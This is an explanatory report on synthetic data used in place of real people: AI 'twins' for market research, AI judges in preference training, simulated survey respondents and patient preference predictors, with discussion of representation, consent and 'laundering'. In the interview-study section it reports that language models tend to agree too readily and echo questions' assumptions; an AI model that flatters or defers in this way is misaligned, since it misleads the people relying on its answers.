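# Synthetic data as a substitute for the people it represents

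## Synthetic stand-ins and where they replace people

Synthetic data is produced by a model or procedure and has no one-to-one counterpart in a real person or event. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train and test their systems on it, and market researchers have begun to sell it in place of survey answers. Much of it, such as machine-written arithmetic problems, replaces nobody. The contested uses involve stand-ins, meaning synthetic records, simulated survey respondents or AI raters used in place of data from real people.

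In 2025, CVS Health, the American pharmacy company, used AI stand-ins for patients to learn what would persuade people to take their prescribed drugs. Millions of people leave prescriptions unfilled, and many others stop treatment early. According to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), the company tested ideas on 400,000 "agentic twins", AI programs that imitate real people. Simile, the start-up that supplied the twins, says it built them from 2.9 million responses by more than 400,000 consenting participants. Before paying for pilots with real patients, CVS staff tried reminder schedules, educational material and benefit designs on the twins to find the combinations that most increased their intention to refill. A model generated the answers to these new questions, while real people had answered only the earlier ones.

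### What counts as synthetic

Twins don't fit the definition perfectly, since each is based on a real person. But their answers are still synthetic, because that person never gave them.

Synthetic data is made in three ways. Most often now, a model generates it, as when someone asks a language model for two thousand complaints to a bank. People can also alter real records. *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data* (Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping site operating in India whose engineers took correctly spelled queries from the search logs and added the kinds of mistakes customers make, such as "metras" for "mattress". The third way is to build data by rule. Pratapa and colleagues (2018), whose work appears in the same analysis, assembled sentences mixing English and Spanish by following a linguistic theory of where bilingual speakers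 switch languages.

The generator is the model or procedure that produces the synthetic data. The designer is whoever chooses the generator, its prompts, the categories and the checks. There is always a designer, which is one reason Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, prefer to describe a spectrum between real and synthetic data.

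### The people around a dataset

End users are not the only people with a stake in a language model. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish data subjects, whose writing goes into the training text, often without their knowledge; annotators, who label examples or rank a model's outputs; moderators, who look for harmful behaviour before release; and end users, who type the requests. A model can also affect people who never use it, such as a patient whose physician uses one to write up clinical notes. Affected people are those whom a system's behaviour helps or harms, whether or not they supplied data for it.

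These groups do not fully overlap. A CVS customer who never joined a research panel contributed nothing to the twins, yet may receive reminders chosen using the twins' responses. It therefore matters whom a stand-in replaces. An AI rater replaces an annotator, who may have had nothing in common with the affected people, whereas a simulated patient replaces the affected people themselves. Human labels also reflect more than what annotators think. Ziems and colleagues note that a project manager or paying client often decides which values the labels should favour. One cannot tell from a label whether the rater was applying the designer's judgment, informing it, or exercising a right to decide.

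### How preferences train a language model

After its initial training on text, a language model can continue a passage plausibly but won't necessarily answer a question well. Developers commonly use people's preferences to improve its answers.

Raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Their choices make up the preference data. The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. The usual formula takes the probability that raters prefer response A to response B to be 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points about 95. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. In the last step the language model writes new responses, the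 reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.)

People take part in this process only by comparing responses. The reward model then scores many responses that no rater has seen. If a machine also makes the comparisons, the human contribution is limited to the designer's written instructions and whatever the machine learned in its own training.

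An AI judge is a language model that produces preference labels or scores in place of a human rater, and its output is called AI feedback. One practitioner whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed gave GPT-4 a document, a summary of it and a marking scheme, and GPT-4 scored the summary from 1 to 7. Several other practitioners did not at first regard such scores as synthetic data, or as data at all. Kapania and colleagues count them as synthetic data because they replace labels that human evaluators would often have supplied. The classification matters because a team that does not think of its scores as data has little reason to validate them.

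Simulated respondents depend on a different method, the persona prompt, which instructs a language model to answer as a person with stated characteristics. The prompt can be a line of demographic description or a detailed profile. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave their models eight earlier answers from a real respondent and, in the fullest version, fifteen facts from that person's demographic record, then asked another question from the same survey. The model returns a probability for each permitted answer. Averaging these probabilities over a thousand respondents produces a simulated poll.

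### Where substitution happens, and why

Synthetic stand-ins replace people mainly in training data, opinion research and preference training. In training data, developers add synthetic examples of an under-represented group so that a model will work better for that group, a practice called fairness augmentation. Face recognition developers adopted it early because a diverse set of photographs is hard to collect. In opinion research, researchers use persona prompts in place of respondents. In preference training, AI judges make the comparisons instead of people. The professions involved are different and seldom cite one another, but in each case a designer describes some people, or the standards they would apply, and a generator fills in the rest.

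People most readily cite cost as a reason for using synthetic data. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026), and fewer people respond than used to. Experts cost more, and one of Kapania and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on red-teaming (deliberately searching for inputs that make a model misbehave), estimated that a hired cybersecurity specialist could spend forty-five minutes on a single sample. Another worked in an organisation where dozens of teams evaluated models every week, producing far more output than human reviewers could score. If the human evaluation was never going to happen, the fair comparison is between synthetic data and no data, which makes the argument for synthetic data stronger than it first appears.

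A related reason for using stand-ins is that some people are hard to survey. Simile recommends its twins especially for patients with chronic conditions, whom ordinary surveys reach slowly, expensively and unevenly. It would also be hardest to find enough real answers from these patients to check the twins against. Simile's *The Simulation Company* argues that companies should not try out their decisions on real customers, just as pilots do not train with real passengers. But the makers of flight simulators have a good theory of flight and real aircraft to test their simulators against.

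Privacy rules also give companies a reason to use synthetic data. A practitioner told Kapania and colleagues that the company had to delete real customers' feedback after 30 days but did not have to delete the synthetic version. A responsible-AI specialist in the same study objected that a generator can portray a group well only if it has taken in a lot of information about that group, so protecting one set of people's privacy may mean reducing another's.

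The last reason to use stand-ins, and the only one that concerns annotators' welfare, is that they can spare people harmful material. Someone has to decide whether a model's output is a graphic description of violence, and researchers have linked such work to psychological distress and trauma. If an AI judge handles the obvious cases, annotators need only see the subtle ones.

### How developers check what they generate

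Nobody has a reliable count of how often synthetic data replaces people. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a figure from the consultancy Gartner that over 60 per cent of the data in AI and analytics projects is synthetic, but this includes synthetic data that replaces no one. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and IBM have all reported using synthetic data or advertised their models' ability to make it. Interviews by Kapania and colleagues are more informative about what happens inside such companies. Between May and August 2024, they spoke to 19 practitioners who build generative AI and 10 specialists in responsible AI, across 14 American organisations, and found synthetic data generators in use at nearly every stage of development.

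Practitioners most often validated the output by looking at some of it, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One would scroll through a new dataset and ask whether it made sense, and another checked every few weeks. One team accepted items if the generator itself expressed more than 90 per cent confidence in them, which is circular. A few did better by running small studies with doctors or other experts, or by training a model on a small synthetic sample to measure the effect.

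Checking outputs by eye catches some failures. A developer who wanted a simulator to voice a range of cultural identities, so as to test a model for stereotypes, found that "all the responses were about tacos". A single example mentioning Mexican food had got into the instructions and overridden the rest. That failure was obvious, but replies that were only slightly too alike, or slightly too close to what the developer expected, would probably have passed. Practitioners had few other checks. One measured diversity by counting how many outputs in a thousand were not repeats, and another could find no clear sign of whether the data reflected under-represented groups. A third complained that text written in the voice of a marginalised group "almost feels like a caricature", and blamed training data written about such groups instead of by them. Several knew that their checks were thin and cited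 deadlines as the reason.

A sample of twenty-nine volunteers cannot show how often any of this happens. All the practitioners worked in the United States, most of them with text, and the models they mentioned, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date. Better generators will make fewer errors like the taco example, but the remaining errors will be harder to spot by scrolling through the data.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched five leading conferences in AI and computational linguistics for papers on generating synthetic text, narrowed 756 candidates to 52, the oldest from 2008, and examined the assumptions behind their methods. Forty-seven of the papers reused existing datasets, and 46 generated text with a language model. About half mentioned diversity. Only one, the paper on the shopping site with the misspelled queries, began from a specific group of users. The site's engineers knew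 that few people in India are at ease in English, so they sorted the errors in customers' logged queries into types and made sure that the frequent ones were also frequent in the synthetic data.

Shi, Chen and Zhao (2024) constructed preference data for safety training, including a self-harm category for content that encourages self-harm or gives instructions for it. For this category, they drew on a dataset built to distinguish depression from suicidal tendencies. People who write about their own despair are not encouraging or teaching self-harm, but a model trained on the mixture may fail to tell the two kinds of writing apart.

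Thirty-two of the 52 papers used human evaluators, but they often judged whether the text seemed human, based on whether it was fluent, coherent and engaging, or resembled a real therapy transcript. Text can pass that test and still misrepresent what the people concerned would have said. The count of one in 52 also needs careful interpretation, because a paper proposing a general method has no obvious reason to start from a particular public, and the figure describes what conferences publish, not how companies build products.

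### The market for simulated people

Commercial use has grown fastest in simulated opinion. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, counts "multiple hot startups and hundreds of research papers" and says he is baffled by both. Of the start-ups that have recently disclosed figures, Simile is the best funded. It closed a $100 million round in February 2026, according to its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026), and on 30 July it announced another $200 million at a $2 billion valuation. The Star lists Deloitte and the financial app Wealthfront among Simile's clients, and Aaru, Artificial Societies, Helm and Rehearsals among its competitors. CVS, Simile's most prominent customer, also has a financial interest in the company because its venture arm is an investor.

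Simile built its core model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people and tested it on new answers from the same panel. It has since added data from a few million more people through Gallup and other partners. Its head of product says its responses are 85 to 99 per cent accurate, depending on the scenario and the population. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, points out that these are the company's own figures and that others dispute the premise. Simile charges partly by the number of agents, which can run into the millions, but creating more agents does not add interviews with real people.

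Established pollsters differ in how they use synthetic respondents. YouGov now sells Parallax, which draws answers from AI twins of individual members of its panel and lets clients check them with a quick survey of real people. YouGov acknowledges that the product cannot replace studies tracking opinion over time. Starting in autumn 2025, Gallup interviewed about 1,000 panel members to build agents with Simile, but Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, promise that its published population estimates will not include simulated answers. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, explains that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Pew did build digital twins of its own panelists as an experiment, but Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really*, concludes that AI cannot really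 replace human respondents.

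## What people contribute that a stand-in might not

The case for stand-ins comes down to a short argument:

1. Raters and respondents matter to a project only for the information in their answers.
2. A model can supply that information accurately.
3. So replacing them with a model loses nothing.

Most disputes concern the second premise, which experiments can test task by task. The first premise is a claim about why anyone asks people at all, and accuracy scores are not evidence for or against it. If it is false, the conclusion does not follow even if a model passes every accuracy test.

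Sometimes a project needs only the answers people give. If it pays someone to mark which photographs contain a stop sign, it is no worse off when software produces the same marks. But few of us would accept a verdict from a machine just because it usually agrees with juries, even though a juror also does little more than listen and give an answer.

### Three roles a rater can play

The difference lies in the reason for following the answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds three such reasons in the work of people who rate language models' responses. (RLHF is reinforcement learning with human feedback, the usual name for the preference training described above.)

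Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide. If the designers think a rater got a case wrong, they have no reason to defer to the rater. An OpenAI team worked this way in 2020 when it trained a model to summarise text. The team wanted summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments".

When a rater's answer is treated as evidence, it is a reason to believe something about a fact, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Designers who disagree with a rater who is well placed to know should at least consider whether they are the ones who are mistaken.

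When raters have authority, their answer counts because they are the ones who gave it. They settle what the system should do, and the designers have reason to comply even if they think the decision is wrong. In Coyne's account, this authority would require a randomly chosen or otherwise representative group, a sort of "mini-legislature", and a developer that had agreed to let the group decide. Coyne doesn't suggest that a lone paid rater has it.

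Coyne draws different consequences from each role for the design of a rating project:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy | Against the designers' own labels, or by how far raters agree with one another | One verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
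| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Whether the response is true or harmful, given what the rater knows | By how far raters agree with one another | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Whether the community would find the response offensive | Not by agreement, since the community may be divided | Percentages, which preserve the division |
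| Authority | A random, representative group | Whether the system should be able to give the response | Not by agreement with the designers or with one another | By a fair procedure, with majority rule as a common starting point |

A project can go wrong by confusing the different roles people play in it. A developer who recruits a representative sample and then drops everyone who disagrees with the designers no longer has a representative sample. Vague instructions cause a less obvious form of the same confusion. If raters read only that responses should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some will guess at company policy and others will consult their own conscience, which Coyne thinks may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

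The role people should play depends on the question. Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone to the company, since it owns the product and no fact settles the matter. Questions about offensiveness require evidence about a community, and questions about drug doses require factual evidence. Coyne treats whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American election as a question of authority. The election has a factual answer, but a policy of refusing to give it affects the whole public.

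### What replacement does to each role

When a rater's job is to apply the designer's judgment, replacing the rater with an AI is harmless as long as the designer agrees with the labels. A company that wants a neutral tone, and needs the labels to reflect only its own view, can label a few hundred responses itself, compare the AI judge's choices with its own, and rewrite the instructions until they match. But the company would also have to agree with the labels it hasn't checked, and the "eyeballing" common among practitioners is weak evidence that it would.

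When people's answers are used as evidence, their value depends on accuracy, and a stand-in that is accurate on single questions may still not be enough. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem describes part of the value of having many raters. If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and err independently, their majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such people the figure is about 98 per cent. Asking one model 101 times brings no comparable gain, because a model that misunderstands the question will tend to misunderstand it every time. A single model may still beat the majority if it is accurate enough on its own.

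People can also supply evidence. Coyne notes that people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss, which is a reason to recruit a wide range of raters even when the question has a factual answer. A stand-in can replace them only if someone has already written down what they know or the model can work it out.

If people are consulted to give them authority over a decision, replacing them with a model defeats the purpose. A model that matched a citizens' panel on every past question would give a developer excellent evidence of what the panel would decide next. But the developer would still decide whether to follow the prediction, and could rewrite the prompt after an unwelcome answer. The model also isn't a member of the public chosen by lot, as the panel's members are.

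This counts against one of Coyne's own examples. Gordon and colleagues (2022) proposed "jury learning", in which a practitioner specifies which groups should decide whether, say, a comment is toxic, and in what proportions. Coyne classes it under authority because it makes the choice of whose judgment counts explicit. But the method predicts jurors' votes on new comments by modeling the individual annotators in a dataset, and the practitioner picks the jury. It is better described as giving the practitioner careful evidence about several groups, to use at their discretion.

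A group with standing could decide to delegate to an AI judge. Coyne points out that if a representative body writes the principles the judge applies, the judge extends that body's judgment instead of the developer's. The judge's authority then comes from that body and lasts only while the body can change the principles.

### Resembling people and acting for them

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, make a broader case against the first premise. They reviewed 16 proposals (13 papers and three commercial products) for replacing human participants with language models. Fourteen cited speed as a reason, eight cited cost, eight cited the diversity of the data, and six cited the protection of participants from harm. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may correct many technical faults, such as invented facts, opinions that date from training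 and poor coverage of minority views. Their main claim is that substitution conflicts with representation, inclusion and understanding however good the models become.

Representation here means making people's needs and interests present in a project, and responding when these change. Inclusion means sharing power. Real participants can withhold data, drop out, complain or resist, and someone who sees misconduct can report it to a regulator or a newspaper. When a model replaces them, some of these powers pass to the developer and others disappear.

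The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of "representation" in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). One thing can represent another by resembling it, as a map or a well-drawn sample does. A person can represent others by acting for them, which Pitkin, as Agnew and colleagues quote her, describes as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". A person can also represent others because they authorised it, as clients authorise a lawyer. Someone or something can represent people in one of these senses but not another. A lawyer need not resemble the client, and a random sample of voters may closely resemble the electorate without having any power to pass a law.

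Accuracy tests on simulated people measure how closely they resemble the people they represent. CVS used its twins to find ways of persuading patients to refill prescriptions. Accurate twins could help the company discover which reminders patients welcome, but they could equally help it find the message that best overcomes a patient's sound reasons for stopping a drug. Whether anyone is acting for the patients therefore depends entirely on what CVS does with the results. The people who agree to let a company model them also haven't been elected by its other customers to represent them.

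The argument from understanding is less secure. Agnew and colleagues argue that when a person clicks "2" on a seven-point scale, a researcher can interpret the click only by imagining being in that person's place. If an alien appeared in the laboratory and nudged the mouse, registering a 2, the researcher would have no grounds for recording a preference. Language models are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues think a researcher's ability to imagine being in a model's place is still very limited.

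This seems right for a researcher who wants to know why people do what they do. But a company that wants to predict which web page customers will choose doesn't need to know why they choose it. A long record of correct predictions would be enough, as it is for a barometer, so the company only needs to ask how accurate the stand-in is.

### Interviewing a language model

*'Simulacrum of Stories'* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) examines language models as interviewees. Nineteen researchers who conduct interviews for a living each brought a transcript from a recent project. They wrote a persona prompt describing one of their participants, interviewed GPT-4-turbo for 30 to 45 minutes, and compared the results.

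Many researchers who interviewed a model in place of their participants were surprised at how familiar its answers sounded. One who had studied care homes for older people recognised residents' complaints about having no say over their daily routines. Differences emerged in longer conversations. The model's answers tended to follow whatever the question presupposed, whereas real participants had sometimes corrected the researcher. One researcher had assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers too little information, and some drivers told her they got all they needed about their work history. Real students in a study of remote learning had brought their own grievances and their own vocabulary, which the researcher then adopted. Occupational therapists had described best practice in a first interview and admitted by the fourth day that they often departed from it, but the model's answers covered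 only best practice. In a study of management by algorithm, the model's account of a fictitious worker included advantages that managers believe in but workers seldom notice.

Hoda Heidari, one of the study's senior researchers, concludes in Carnegie Mellon University's *Can Generative AI Replace Humans in Qualitative Research Studies?* that people contribute nuances a model cannot, "no matter how good the technology is". The interviews can't establish that, because they involved only one model from early 2024, with short prompts and no further training, and judges whose own craft was in question. Language models are known to agree too readily, and developers may well reduce this fault. To find out what would still be missing however good the technology became, one has to assume it is perfect.

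### A perfect simulator

If a generator could predict without error what any affected person would answer to any question at any moment, including their hesitations and complaints about wording, the second premise would be true. Would it still matter whether anyone asked the people themselves?

If a simulator provided all the information that real people would, it would restore much of what the interviewers missed. The simulated drivers would reject the question's assumption, and the simulated therapists would contradict themselves on the fourth day. A designer who asked open questions could even learn that people thought the whole project was misconceived, and could find out what they would change about a question. But the designer could ignore this information, whereas a group of real participants who reject a question can refuse to continue until someone changes it.

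The difference is clearest when a person refuses to answer. One researcher in the interview study recalled a gig worker who evidently knew more about a subject than he wanted to say. He stopped talking, and she did not find out. Replacing him with a more accurate simulator would make the loss of that refusal worse. A perfect simulator would correctly predict his silence, but it would also predict what he would have told a close friend, so a designer could get the answer anyway.

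Consent also has to come from the people themselves. If a simulator predicts that nine in ten people would let a company train on their messages, nobody has yet agreed, and anyone who would refuse depends on the company's goodwill to be left out.

People who take part in a consultation can also hold the company to account. They remember what they told it, can compare that with the product that follows, and can complain in public if the two don't match. With a simulated panel, only the designer knows what the answers were. If a country installed the winner predicted by a perfect forecast instead of holding an election, it would get the same government, but no voter could demand a recount, and the winner would owe the office to the forecasters.

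Some people think having a say is worth something in itself, even if a designer always does what a simulator predicts they would want. But someone who cares only about results also has a reason to keep asking some of the people some of the time. The only way to know whether the simulator is right is to ask real people and let them contradict it, and this check has to continue because people's opinions keep changing.

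### Raters who never had a say

Anyone who has worked as a rater may find all this beside the point. Most raters are hired workers. They don't set the questions, and nobody consults them about the product.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences in 2022. In a passage that Coyne quotes, the researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They wrote the labellers' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also screened applicants for agreement with their own labels, with 75 per cent as a soft cut-off, and scored applicants' written responses to sensitive prompts. An applicant who consistently disagreed with the researchers would probably not have been hired.

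Replacing raters like these with an AI judge takes no authority away from them, because they had none to begin with. This answers much of the criticism of AI feedback in general.

It doesn't cover every rater, though. An Anthropic team that published its methods in the same year let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not select them for agreement. Coyne reads this as a search for evidence of what such people think. On that reading, a replacement has to represent their views accurately. Even for InstructGPT, a rater who raised a difficult case in the chat room showed the researchers something their instructions didn't settle. An AI judge told to pick a response will usually pick one without raising the difficulty.

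A company that relies on this reply concedes that its model follows the company's preferences, so it cannot also advertise the model as reflecting the public's. Coyne warns that making both claims comes close to "agency laundering", in which responsibility seems to pass to the raters while the company keeps control.

### When the person cannot speak

The losses in the perfect-simulator case all depend on there being someone the designer could have asked, but some people cannot answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

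In many countries, relatives deciding for a patient who can't are supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would decide if able to, and a moral claim that others should follow the answer. A model can help only with predicting what the patient would decide.

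In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested that hospitals could survey the public about hypothetical treatments and predict a patient's wishes from traits such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that this would treat the patient as an average person of their age and background. Earp and colleagues propose instead to train a language model further on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and any questionnaires they had filled in. The patient's family could then consult the model as one source of advice among others.

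The first premise looks much stronger here. S cannot refuse, rephrase the question or hold anyone to account, whoever decides for her. The alternative to the predictor is her relatives' guesses, which Earp and colleagues describe as only slightly better than chance under research conditions. Patients also seem to care about accuracy. In research that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8 per cent still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what the patient wants.

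Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, denies that giving a patient the "right" treatment amounts to respecting their autonomy, but argues that a predictor might still be justified because it honours the patient's identity or eases the burden on relatives. Part of the disagreement is over what "autonomy" means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which reports a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity. If autonomy means making one's own decision, neither a predictor nor her husband can preserve it for S. If it means that decisions fit her values, a good predictor may help.

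In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) respond to Annoni's further argument that if matching someone's values were enough to respect their autonomy, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo, as long as doing so suited the patient's outlook. They reply that a competent patient's present choice comes first, and that doctors should turn to advance directives, and then to inferred values, only when no such choice is possible.

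That is a good answer for S, but it also limits what her case can justify elsewhere, because survey respondents can still speak. If a company predicts its customers' views because asking them is slow, it is acting more like the doctor with the placebo than like S's husband, though far less is at stake.

Even S might not have wanted a machine to guess her wishes. Some people may object to others inferring their wishes from social media posts, however accurate the inference. Earp and colleagues therefore want people to decide in advance whether to have a predictor and what data it should use. If no one asked the patient in time, they leave open whether relatives may consent instead. They also hope the model could infer how a patient would want others to make the decision. That may help show whether S would have wanted her parents involved, but it is circular to use the predictor to find out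 whether she would have accepted it.

It is still uncertain how accurate such a tool would be. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues report that they have not yet completed a detailed prototype. Another group has built a related system with different machine-learning methods and reached up to 70.6 per cent accuracy, which the group describes as on par with or better than typical human surrogates. If that is right, relatives do rather better than "slightly above chance" suggests. Researchers can obtain such figures only by testing predictions against the answers of people who are still competent, usually about hypothetical illnesses, so nobody can check a prediction about S in this way.

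Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that the personalised predictor, or "P4", could help even if it worked as designed. If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family should read the message itself and see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, details that the extra training would obscure. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will draw on patterns from the general population and may express them in S's style. Marchegiani instead proposes software that searches the patient's records and shows the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and context.

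The dilemma oversimplifies a little, because scattered remarks about risk, religion and dependence might settle a good deal only when taken together, and distressed relatives may be bad at combining them. But a family reading S's own messages can at least tell her words from their own conclusions.

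## When a stand-in presents the designer's assumptions as other people's views

Readers of a simulated survey can rarely tell the group's opinions from the designer's. The sentence "81 per cent of wheelchair users prefer this design" looks the same whether the figure comes from wheelchair users' answers or from a designer's prompt, and even the designer may not know how much the prompt influenced it. "Laundering" is a good word for the worst cases, but it needs an exact definition, or people will apply it to any simulation whose results they dislike.

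### Agency laundering and misattribution

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, argue that people can hide their responsibility for a decision much as criminals hide the source of their money by mixing it with an honest business's takings. They imagine a department chair who wants to abolish "phlogiston studies". She has the power to do it herself but doesn't want to face the scholars who work on it. She gives control of the curriculum to a committee of colleagues, knowing they want the subject gone, and when people complain, she says the committee decided.

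On their definition, someone responsible for a matter launders agency by giving another person, process or machine a part in it and presenting that helper as neutral, reliable or the like. This must obscure how far the responsible person caused the outcome, and so lead them to fail to account for it properly. The chair wrongs her colleagues, even if phlogiston studies should have been eliminated, because they cannot ask for her reasons when she seems to owe them only an explanation of why she set up a committee.

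Companies can do the same with software. Uber's app has told drivers to expect surge pricing (higher fares at busy times). This drew more drivers to the area, which made the higher fares less likely. When the fares failed to appear, Uber blamed the market. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering because Uber had designed the system that drew the drivers in. They don't count the app's reminders that a driver is close to her earnings target, since Uber openly says it uses these to keep people driving.

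In preference training, the closest fault is what Coyne calls misattribution, in which a developer publicly misdescribes its rating process. For example, a company might train a model on its own preferences but advertise the model as reflecting the public's.

Both ideas concern who must answer for a decision. With stand-ins it is often unclear whose opinion the decision rests on in the first place. Laundering, in the sense used from here on, means presenting a designer's own assumptions as the views or features of other people, with no check against those people that could have failed. It has three conditions:

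1. The designer's choices largely fix the content.
2. Someone credits the result to the group.
3. No data from the group could have overturned it.

This three-part test was developed for this report. It draws on Rubel and colleagues' idea of hiding one's own part in a result and Coyne's idea of a mismatch between a process and its description, but neither work proposes the test.

The designer's choices "largely fix" a result if other reasonable choices would have changed it substantially while the group's opinions stayed the same. The test refers to choices rather than beliefs because designers who let a model make up the details adopt its assumptions even if they don't share them. Data from the group can overturn a result only if somebody compares the result with real answers and is willing to change or withdraw it if the two differ.

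A designer can present their own assumptions as other people's views without being dishonest. The chair knew what she was doing, but a designer who scrolls through some personas and finds them convincing may be sincere. Similarly, Rubel and colleagues think Facebook laundered its agency, even if it was merely negligent, when its advertising system suggested extra categories to a buyer trying to reach anti-Semites.

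### What laundering is not

A telephone poll that reaches too few young people is biased, but it does not launder the designer's assumptions, because people's answers produced the figure and more answers from the young would change it. An honest modelling error is not laundering either. If a designer predicts a group's answers, compares the predictions with a real sample and reports that they were eight points out on average, the group's answers could have discredited the model. An engineer who writes "assume that 60 per cent of wheelchair users will want this" has invented a figure, but does not attribute it to anyone else, and colleagues can dispute it as an assumption.

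A closer term is participation-washing, which Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) use in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* for involving real people in ways that exploit them or give them no influence. They distinguish three kinds of participation: participation as work, such as labelling images for a dataset or solving CAPTCHAs; participation as consultation, which is short and occasional; and participation as justice, which requires a lasting partnership. Consultation can become a performance. For example, some cities require workshops with residents before they approve a building project, but the experts who run the workshops may ignore what residents say.

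In that case the residents did speak, and the deception is about how much their participation counted, whereas with laundering they may never have taken part. A developer can do both by ignoring the residents' objections and then announcing that the community chose the scheme. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) connects the criticism with Sherry Arnstein's much older "Ladder of Citizen Participation", which ranks procedures by how much power they give citizens. A simulated workshop is not even on the bottom rung, because no citizen takes part.

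### Where the assumptions enter

A designer decides which facts about a person to include in a persona prompt. If these include the person's politics, the simulated answers may depend on them far too much. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in simulated answers. Larger models did not reduce the exaggeration. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) also found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. A designer who assumes that party matters is therefore likely to get answers that seem to confirm it, even when real people's views differ little by party.

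Many designers then let a language model fill in the rest of the person. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. They drew basic personas from American census data without using a model, recording facts such as age, sex, race and state. Language models then added increasing amounts of detail. Some personas gained an income, education and occupation from fixed lists, others also gained open-ended details such as political affiliation and leisure interests, and the freest versions were full descriptions in prose. Six models produced about a million personas, which the researchers used to simulate three presidential elections and the answers to 500 questions from real opinion surveys.

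The least detailed personas came closest to the real vote. The more of the persona a model wrote, the further the simulated voters moved to the left. At the extreme, when Llama 3.1 70B supplied both the personas and their votes, Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. Instructions to remain neutral made no substantial difference. The more detailed personas also tended to prefer an expensive green car to a cheaper one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*, though Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to compare with these. They suspect that the personas' tone explains the pattern, because longer descriptions were more cheerful, often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship.

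A designer can publish a simulation in which Wyoming votes Democratic without believing that it will. The important choice was to let the model write the personas.

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave their models even less information. They gave each of five models 826 completed personality questionnaires with simulated answers and asked it to invent a person to match each one. The invented people were about 30 on average and mostly lived in large American cities. None was Muslim or Jewish. GPT-3.5 made 91 per cent of its people women, while Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the open models, made all of its people white heterosexual men.

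Amidei and colleagues then altered the questionnaires to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of LGBTQ+ people rose from 30 to 94 per cent in GPT-4o's population and from 3 to 99 per cent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but stayed below 1 per cent in GPT-3.5's. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking the trait with being LGBTQ+. When the GPT-4o and Claude personas took the personality test again, they scored roughly as intended, so this obvious check would have missed the fault. It compares the personas only with the designer's own input, not with answers from real gay or lesbian people.

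The choice of model can reverse a result. Most of the models Li and colleagues tried leaned left, but Yi-34B Chat leaned heavily to the right.

Question wording affects human respondents too, which is why pollsters test it. Simulated respondents may also give the same answers when a change in wording should change them. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, cites an experiment in which Schröder and colleagues made small wording changes that altered the meaning of moral scenarios. People changed their ratings, but the models' ratings remained almost identical.

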